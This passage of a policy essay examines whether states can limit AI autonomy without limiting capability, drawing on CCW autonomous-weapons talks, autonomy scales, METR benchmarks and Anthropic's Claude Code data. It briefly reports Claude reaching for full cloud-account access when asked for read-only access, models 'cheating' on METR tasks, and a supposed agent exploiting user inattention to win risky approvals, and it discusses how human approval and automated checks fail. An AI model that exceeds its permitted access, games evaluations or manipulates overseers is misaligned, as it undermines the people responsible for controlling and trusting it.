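# Can rival states agree to restrict autonomy in AI without limiting AI capability?

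## The proposal and the argument behind it

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that artificial intelligence should not act on its own in major military actions. In his view, this has "nothing to do with competition", because the two countries will keep competing for the lead in AI while a human still takes part before either launches a major operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Four days before Bessent's interview, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

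Bessent's remark depends on a distinction between autonomy limits and capability limits. An autonomy limit restricts what an AI system may do without human approval, but leaves its other abilities unrestricted. A capability limit restricts how able a system may be, or how much computing power its makers may use to build it. If rival states could agree on autonomy limits alone, they could remove some of the dangers of AI without asking anyone to fall behind. Governments and researchers disagree about whether such an agreement is possible, both for weapons and for AI more generally.

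### Models, agents and computing power

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. An AI system combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as an interface or a content filter. An AI agent works with little or no human oversight. It plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings by creating files, using the web or handing work to other agents. These definitions follow the glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Chinese and American researchers.

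Computing power is the capacity of specialised chips to do the calculations a model needs. Developers need the most at once during training, when a model learns from data, and far less to run the finished model. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, describe training runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and report that the computing power behind leading models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but adds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training and from extra computing at the time of use. Proposals for capability limits tend to start from chips because governments can count and track them, whereas a system's permission to act alone leaves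 no such physical trace.

"Autonomy" can mean the ability to finish a task without human help, which is a capability like any other, or it can mean delegated authority, the permission and access that people give a system to act without approval. A coding agent may be able to rewrite a bank's payment software overnight, but it has no authority to do so until someone gives it the passwords and tells it not to wait for approval. Autonomy limits restrict this authority to preserve human control, which is the ability of a responsible person to understand, approve, limit and stop what a system does.

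### The existing law

For weapons, states can already build on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. *What is International Humanitarian Law?*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, sets out three principles that govern how parties fight. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including checks that a target is military. The law applies equally to all sides, whoever started the fighting, but apart from a few peacetime duties it applies only during armed conflict. It therefore does not cover an AI agent running a company's accounts or a model that copies itself across the internet in peacetime.

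The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, belongs to this body of law. It restricts weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main text contains general provisions and the bans are in separate protocols, so members can add a protocol when a new weapon appears. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. States join them selectively. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 126 states had joined the convention by July 2023, but only 109 had accepted the laser protocol and 97 the one on unexploded munitions.

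An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2017. These weapons can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. In November 2026 the members gave themselves two more years to work out rules. The convention has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

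### Where in a technology's life a rule applies

"Banning" a technology can mean different things. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) define arms control as any agreement between states on the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, or of particular features and applications of weapons. Treaty titles often show which stages the drafters had in mind. The title of the 1972 convention on biological weapons lists "Development, Production and Stockpiling", and the title of the 1993 convention on chemical weapons adds "Use". The table gives a treaty for each of five stages, with an invented example of a rule on AI autonomy at that stage.

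| Stage | What the rule forbids | Treaty example | Possible rule on AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Designing or building the thing | 1972 Biological Weapons Convention | Train no model for the purpose of copying itself to other machines |
| Testing | Trying it out, or doing so in certain places | 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Run no self-copying trials on networks with an internet connection |
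| Possession | Holding it in stock | 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines | Keep no weapon that can attack without an operator's approval |
| Deployment | Putting it where it could act | Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Connect no AI agent to nuclear command systems |
| Use | Employing it at all, or in certain ways | CCW protocol on incendiary weapons | Launch no major strike without a human decision |

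Most proposals for autonomy limits apply to the deployment and use of AI, while capability limits apply to its development. A rule on use can go further than requiring human approval. For example, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) recommends that governments bar AI-based military systems from nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight.

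A late-stage rule is attractive because it does not restrict the underlying technology, and it has plenty of precedent. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed a series of treaties on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre observe that none was meant to stop the spread of the chemistry or engineering behind these weapons. But the treaties have a poor record in wartime. States have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

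A country can also break a late-stage rule quickly. If it has built an autonomous weapon and promised to keep a human in charge of it, it may need only a software update to break that promise, whereas a country that has promised not to build a missile needs years to build one. Arms-control specialists call a quick move from compliance to the forbidden activity "breakout".

### The five premises

The case for restricting autonomy on its own comes down to five premises:

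1. States can define autonomy apart from capability.
2. Restricting autonomy leaves intact most of what the rivals compete for.
3. Each side does better when both hold back than when neither does.
4. Each side can check the other at a tolerable cost.
5. The restraint survives crises and further technical progress.

If all five hold, rival states have a reason to sign an agreement to limit autonomy and a fair chance of keeping it, while each continues to build the most capable AI it can.

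Without premise 1, states would have nothing definite to sign. Autonomy and capability are easy enough to define separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, treats autonomy as how far an agent acts without the user's involvement, and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks. But it also reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One scale it reproduces runs from a system that can carry out a single automated task to one that can perform every task without oversight or control, so a system that climbs the scale becomes both more able and less supervised. A treaty would have to separate autonomy from capability, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that ambiguous agreements risk a slide into widespread use.

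Premise 2 contains Bessent's point about competition. Péczeli (2024), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, defends a general version of it: states can adapt arms control to manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. But states are least willing to give up what serves them best in war. Scharre and Lamberth call a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to control it. The prospects for an autonomy limit therefore depend heavily on where an AI system's military value comes from. Requiring a person to approve the system's output sacrifices little of that value if it comes from better target recognition or planning, but removes the advantage rivals want if it comes from not having to wait for a person.

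Premise 3 is weaker than it may look because it compares only two situations, mutual restraint and no restraint. A government can accept it and still most prefer a third, in which only its rival holds back. Casper and colleagues describe "areas of mutual interest" between competitors. Their example is Boeing and Airbus, which work together on aviation safety information and standards while competing for sales. That is encouraging, but Casper and colleagues are discussing safety research and risk management, where sharing gives away little competitive edge. A state that gives up a way of fighting could lose much more of its edge.

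Premise 4 is needed because states are tempted to cheat. Checking for cheating costs money, but its main drawback is that it exposes secrets. The openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike, a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Restrictions on software are even harder to check, because a weapon that selects its own targets can look just like one that does not.

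As for premise 5, agreements can work for years and then collapse. Lamberth and Scharre cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, both between Washington and Moscow, as agreements that collapsed because technology or politics changed. AI adds another pressure, because as systems become faster and more reliable, waiting for human approval puts a state that still requires it at a greater disadvantage.

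The five premises are demanding when taken together. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, and most can hold in part. Lamberth and Scharre point out that some states break or escape even the best agreements, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that partly successful agreements can still reduce suffering and improve stability. A limit on AI autonomy may therefore be worth having even if states keep it imperfectly.

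### Three properties

Premises 1 and 2 can hold for one autonomous behaviour and fail for another, so they can't be judged true or false for "autonomy" in general. Three behaviours show how the answer varies.

In autonomous targeting, a weapon chooses and attacks targets without an operator's intervention. The line between ability and authority is fairly clear here, at least in principle, since engineers can build the same drone with or without requiring a person to confirm the target. Premise 2 is in doubt, because a drone that must wait for confirmation is of little use once the enemy has jammed its radio link.

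Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself and runs the copies on other machines without human help, is the opposite case. Hardly any customer wants a model that spreads to computers its owner does not control, so most competitors would lose very little from a ban, except perhaps those planning cyberattacks. But self-replication relies on ordinary skills, such as gaining access to a machine, installing software and finding the money to pay for it. A rule can forbid the act, but removing the ability would make the system worse at many legitimate jobs.

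Premise 2 looks weakest for unsupervised agents, which carry out long tasks with real access and no human approving their steps. An employer can define which steps need approval, but it may not want many of them, because much of an agent's commercial value is that nobody has to watch it. The definition that Casper and colleagues use includes little or no human oversight, and they report that agents' autonomy rose through 2025 as developers released more of them.

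### The main positions

Some hold that limits on autonomy, or on particular uses, are enough for the dangers they address. The campaign Stop Killer Robots seeks such limits for weapons. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for negotiations on a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on these weapons at the Geneva talks in November 2026.

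Others think states must limit capability too, because rules on what AI is permitted to do will not contain a sufficiently dangerous system. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime of this kind, which would set thresholds on the computing power used in training, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

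Some governments oppose any binding limit. The United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). ABC News described the United States and Russia as wanting more freedom to develop these weapons.

Advocates of autonomy limits and advocates of capability limits disagree mainly about premise 5, whether a rule on what AI systems are permitted to do can last while those systems keep improving. The governments that refuse binding rules seem to doubt premise 2, at least for weapons. But a government can refuse a treaty and still accept the principle. The United States opposed binding rules in Geneva in the same week that its Treasury secretary listed the understanding with Xi among the major achievements of Trump's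 trip.

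## Whether autonomy and capability are separate properties

Whether states can define autonomy apart from capability (Premise 1) depends on whether autonomy means the ability to act alone or delegated authority. An agent gets the ability to act alone mainly from training, so a developer who wants to remove it has to change the model, which usually weakens its other skills somewhat. Delegated authority comes from settings, passwords and instructions, so a user can grant or withdraw it in seconds without changing the model.

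In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same model can run with or without a human approving each action, and it can write the same code either way. By default, users used to have to approve each action. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Users can change modes by pressing Shift and Tab, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an administrator can fix the mode for a whole company.

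In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is distinct from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treat it as a choice for the developer. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

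Other researchers link autonomy and capability more closely. *Defining AI Agents* describes a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues in which levels of autonomy correlate with levels of generality, and agents reach the higher levels as their capabilities improve. The two views can be reconciled, because an agent's capability limits how much authority is worth giving it but does not determine how much people actually give it. For example, a company could give a poor agent control of its payroll, even though it would gain nothing by doing so.

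### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers and military planners often describe human control in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for approval before it acts, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A person is "out of the loop" when the system acts and nobody can step in.

Finer scales have existed for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. It also cites the levels of driving automation as evidence that regulators and industry can build on such a scale. For AI agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

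| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Carries out its share of a joint plan | Does the rest, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice on the way | Gives preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only at obstacles and at actions that need a signature | Signs off or refuses, and supplies passwords |
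| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads the logs, and can shut the agent off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a single agent that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user chooses the sources and the agent suggests search terms. At level 4, the agent finds and analyses the data by itself, and the user only enters a password or confirms the format of the report. At level 5, the user receives a finished report. The request, the model, its tools and the computer it runs on are the same at every level.

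People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. At level 4 of the scale, a person approves only the actions that someone has marked as consequential, so a system could meet a requirement for a human in the loop while acting alone nearly all the time. A treaty would have to list the actions that need approval, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential.

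Their definition would also need to change before states could use it. The "user" can be another AI system, so an agent that consults a second AI before each step counts as having little autonomy even if no person is involved. That makes sense for a developer designing a team of agents, but a treaty to keep humans in charge would have to specify that the user is human.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. Examiners would first run the agent without help and class it as level 5 if it succeeded. Otherwise, they would add human involvement step by step until it did. But an agent may need human involvement either because its developer made it wait for approval or because it isn't capable enough to finish alone, and the test would give both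 agents the same low level. A better model would raise the weak agent's level without anyone granting it more authority, so a treaty body would need to record permissions separately.

### How much agents can do and how much people let them do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of ability. It gives agents software tasks that human experts have also attempted, and calculates how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts it will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the figure measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for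 two hours.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse on tasks where a computer cannot check the answer. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

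The trend is clear, but individual estimates depend heavily on the success rate chosen and on how attempts are scored. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%, according to the METR data collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 80% figure matters more for deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, and even that allows one failure in five. For another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts it classed as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes (eWeek, 2026).

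The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the one Google found. If states defined autonomy in a treaty as a number of hours, they would be agreeing to a capability limit, and they would have to argue about scoring rules.

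Authority is harder to study because most of the evidence is private. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on millions of interactions with the company's models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so more than 40% of the time. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). As users gain experience, they move from being in the loop, where they approve actions, to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and step in when needed.

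Anthropic also sampled almost a million "tool calls", or single uses of outside software such as running code or sending an email, by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. These figures are estimates, because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic often could not see what happened in its customers' systems.

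The same study offers some evidence that autonomy and capability can change independently. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone determined turn length, Anthropic reasons, it should have jumped with each new model release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The evidence is suggestive at best, since the product and its users were also changing, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

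That gap has probably narrowed since. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps, so the February figures on human approval are probably too high now. These changes came from a company's decision about a default setting, not from a treaty or new scientific discovery.

### Capable systems that do not act

If authority is separable from ability, a developer could in principle build a very able system and give it no authority. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in 2011 under the name "tool AI". In his description, a tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to the user, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores the possible routes but does not drive the car.

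The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents are worth more because they finish the job, and they become more intelligent because acting helps them learn. An agent can choose which examples to study, which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse than a tool, and will often do better, if it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

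Gwern's argument about intelligence is weaker against autonomy limits than against tool AI, because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. Most of the choices Gwern lists happen inside the computer. A state could let a model choose its own training examples and still require a person's approval before it moves money. Language models also gain much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, which involves no action in the world. Gwern does have a point about practice, since reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what works, has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. But developers can run that practice in closed test environments. A ban on training agents would reduce a country's AI capability, whereas requiring approval in real use would mostly preserve it. The main exception is running experiments in the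 outside world.

Gwern's economic argument concerns premise 2 and is harder to answer. A developer may be able to separate ability from authority but still have strong reasons not to.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues accept that companies are moving toward agents, but propose an alternative they call "Scientist AI." One part would be a model that generates theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. The system would have no goals of its own in the world and very little ability to act on it. Researchers could use it to speed up science. Developers could use it as a guardrail, by having it estimate the chance that another system's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

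The Scientist AI proposal does more than restrict a model's permissions, because it tries to keep goals out of the model during training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why someone might think that necessary. As developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems tend to behave more like agents, whether or not the developers want them to. But anyone who holds a Scientist AI could ask it which action would most probably achieve a goal, pass the answer to an ordinary program that carries it out, and repeat. That loop is an agent, and building it requires no retraining, so a state that wanted assurance about its rival would still have to know what software surrounded the model. Scientist AI is also a rule about what kind of model companies build, which makes it more demanding for competitors than an autonomy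 limit.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes autonomy (independence of action) from generality (the breadth of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it performs them). A program that predicts protein shapes is highly intelligent in this sense, but narrow and passive. Aguirre thinks systems that are strong in one or two of these properties may be manageable, and wants to prevent systems that are strong in all three.

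Autonomy limits have a clear purpose in Aguirre's account, because holding back any one of autonomy, generality and intelligence keeps a system out of the dangerous combination of all three. But the three are not equally hard to change. Generality and intelligence take years of research and a great deal of computing power, whereas granting a system permission to act on its own takes seconds. A system that is strong in both and lacks only permission is already close to the combination Aguirre fears. Aguirre gives one of the clearest accounts of autonomy as a separate property, but still wants capability limits too, and proposes caps on the computing power used to train and run AI.

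### When an approval step gives no control

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about bottlenecks. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

Requiring a human to approve each action can greatly reduce how much a system gets done. Suppose a system proposes 600 actions an hour and an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The operator can clear only 180 an hour, so 70% of the system's throughput is lost. If a faster system proposes 1,200 actions an hour, the operator still clears 180, and the loss rises to 85%. More generally, if a system proposes N actions an hour and each takes t seconds to judge, the share lost is 1 − 3,600 / (N × t) whenever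 the operator cannot keep up.

The loss depends heavily on which actions need approval. One operator could review up to 30% of the 600 proposals without delaying anything. If only irreversible actions needed approval, and they were as rare as the 0.8% that Anthropic found, the operator would review about five an hour, which would take less than two minutes in total. An autonomy limit on office work could therefore cause little loss. In a weapon system, the actions that matter most are all irreversible, so the full calculated loss applies. Employing more operators also reduces the loss, but it costs more. Four operators could judge all 600 proposals, as long as the system did not get any faster.

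The operator can keep up more easily by approving proposals without reading them. At six seconds each, one person can approve all 600 with no loss of throughput, and the system still nominally has a human in the loop. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output with too little checking "automation bias", and the best recent evidence of its extent comes from coding. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests may simply be harmless, so the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

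Anthropic was defending its decision to drop manual approval, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the 13.6% rate for manual approval could be much too low and still leave it behind. This is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty to require human approval, since the version with less human control was much safer in this test. But an automated check leaves no person responsible for the decision, and states may care about that as much as error rates.

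Approval may work better when people make fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans before answering. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent working against its user's interests could exploit the user's inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

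A system that only gives advice can also control what happens. If an ambulance dispatcher always follows software that recommends which vehicle to send, the software determines where every ambulance goes, even though it has no authority to send one. Gwern makes a similar point about navigation apps, which change the traffic across a city because so many drivers follow their advice. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to let the tool act on its own, because it is the most effective resource its owner has.

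Nothing in the software shows whether a dispatcher always obeys it or thinks about each case. Counting how often people overrule the system does not show this either, since they would rarely need to overrule an excellent adviser. A better test is to plant a bad recommendation and see whether anyone catches it, as Anthropic's vendor did. This measures human control, but the result depends on the people and how they work, so a result from one dispatch office is weak evidence about another.

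### What a treaty could define

Permissions are easiest to separate from capability when something outside the model enforces them. If an agent does not have the password to a payment system, and cannot get it, its skill at making payments is irrelevant. States can write such rules without agreeing on what intelligence is or how to measure it. They need a list of actions and a named person who must approve each one.

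Autonomy and capability are harder to separate when restraint depends on the model's own behaviour. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This limits its autonomy without any approval rule, but another round of training could remove the habit. Agents also sometimes try to use more access than they need. Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full control over the company's cloud account before an automated check blocked it. As agents get better at finding ways around obstacles, limits on their access need stronger enforcement to remain as effective.

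The ability to act alone cannot be separated from capability. To finish a week of programming without help, an agent has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and the same skills make it a better assistant at level 1. A treaty that tried to remove these skills would therefore be a limit on capability.

Premise 1 therefore holds for delegated authority, the part of autonomy that autonomy limits are meant to restrict. States can define an approval step precisely enough to put it in a treaty. But whether the approver exercises any judgement depends on their workload, training and available time, and a definition of autonomy that ignores these would allow an operator to approve 600 actions an hour without reading them.

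## Autonomous targeting and the Geneva talks

Diplomats have made more progress on limiting autonomy in weapons than in any other use of AI. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", which states could later use to draft a treaty or a declaration. The group had met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. None of the convention's 128 parties blocked the report, though any of them could have. The elements are not binding, but they show how far the main military powers can agree on what an autonomous weapon is and what people must still do when an army uses one.

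### The definition

The expert group (GGE on LAWS) revised a single draft from session to session. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The system "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. Identifying a target means recognising an object as, say, a tank, selecting it means choosing that tank to attack, and engaging it means attacking. A weapon still meets the definition if a person describes the target in advance, for example by ordering a drone to destroy any tank it finds.

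Paragraph 25 of the September report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) changed the wording. The components now need only be "operating together", and the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

"Can" and "is capable of" mean the same thing in ordinary English. The new phrase matters because of what the chair said a few hours before the group adopted the report. According to an unofficial, machine-made transcript from the United Nations, he stated that "is capable of" applies to everything after it, including the lethal result. The definition does not depend on a system's main function or its designers' purpose, and the group had considered and rejected wording that would have made it do so. An army therefore could not take a weapon out of the definition by calling it defensive. It seems that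 ordering operators to approve each shot would not take it out either, as long as the weapon could attack without them.

The definition therefore depends on whether a weapon can act alone, not on whether it has been authorized to. This is an advantage for a treaty because a software setting can change that authorization, so a definition based on it might cover a weapon one day and not the next.

The phrase "operating together" also has a drawback, which the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon. The new phrase is looser. In a modern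 network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a separate program may confirm it and a launcher elsewhere may fire, and these roles can pass to other equipment as the fighting moves. Read literally, the definition could cover any sensor or program capable of contributing to an attack. The chair maintained that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one, but Sari doubts this.

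A wide definition might require states to carry out more legal reviews. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, member states must check whether a new weapon would break international law. Sari warns that states may also have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon if it might contribute to an autonomous attack, and thinks it unclear whether the group intended this. If an army used one image-recognition program for both mapping and targeting, the program could come under review, but the army could still improve it. It is therefore unclear exactly what the definition covers, but this objection does not show that it limits capability.

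### What the rules restrict

The definition only determines which weapons the rules apply to. The rules are mostly about use, and the firmest ones in the December draft largely restate existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. They also may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects of its attack as that law requires.

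The more novel part lists measures that states "should" take to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commanders would limit the types of target, the length of the operation, the area it covers and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. They would also make sure they could deactivate the weapon in time or that it would disable or destroy itself. The weapon could not significantly change the limits of its own mission, including by learning during the operation, without a person's involvement.

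For example, a commander might send out 20 drones with permission to attack armoured vehicles inside a five-kilometre square for two hours, with one attack allowed per drone. The commander could instead give the same drones a whole province and two days, and they would see, fly and aim exactly as well. Most of the limits on the list therefore clearly restrict autonomy rather than capability.

Two of the rules come closer to limiting capability. One bars changing a mission's limits through learning in the field, so an army gives up a technical feature that could be useful against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. The other, on foreseeable effects, bars a weapon that performs very well on average but sometimes does things its commander could not have expected. That rule sets a minimum standard of reliability without capping performance, and better engineering would make it easier to meet.

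Some governments still wanted assurances about research. Before the group adopted its report, Turkey put on record that nothing in it should affect legitimate research, development and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Four days later, at a meeting to prepare the November conference, India asked that no future framework "impede legitimate research, development and peaceful use" of new technologies, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Both governments evidently feared that a rule on use could become a rule on capability, even though the text left research almost untouched.

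### What the group left out

The text became considerably weaker as states negotiated toward consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The table compares earlier drafts with the text as it stood in September.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Deleted on 3 September |
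| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References deleted |
| Targets | Use against "military objects" only | Deleted by the July 2026 draft |
| Attacks on people | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | References deleted |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference deleted |
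| Mission limits | No significant change by the weapon itself | Among the missing elements, according to France |

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's reasons for deleting the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like treaty language. "Should" would have been worse, because it might have weakened states' existing duties. The chair therefore left the subject for future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision but did not block the text.

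The group seems to have dropped or weakened the rule on mission limits in its last few hours of work, though this is harder to establish. On the evening of 4 September, Turkey was still discussing the rule, which it interpreted as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised. Four days later, France listed mission limits among the subjects that were missing from the report and needed more work.

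The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is most concerned about the two rows on targets. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could end up using these weapons.

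The ICRC wants to limit the objects that autonomous weapons may attack to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon instructed while the bus held troops might strike once civilians are back on board. This risk doesn't arise with a tank, which remains military. The ICRC reads the phrase "military objects" in the December draft as imposing this restriction.

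These deletions are evidence about whether rivals would accept limits on autonomy that left their capabilities alone. Removing the rules on manufacture and development, which covered earlier stages of a weapon's life, did bring the text closer to limiting only autonomy. But the group also dropped a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only targets such as tanks and ships, even though that rule would not have restricted research. Some governments wanted more freedom over use as well as development.

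### The definition applied to three weapons

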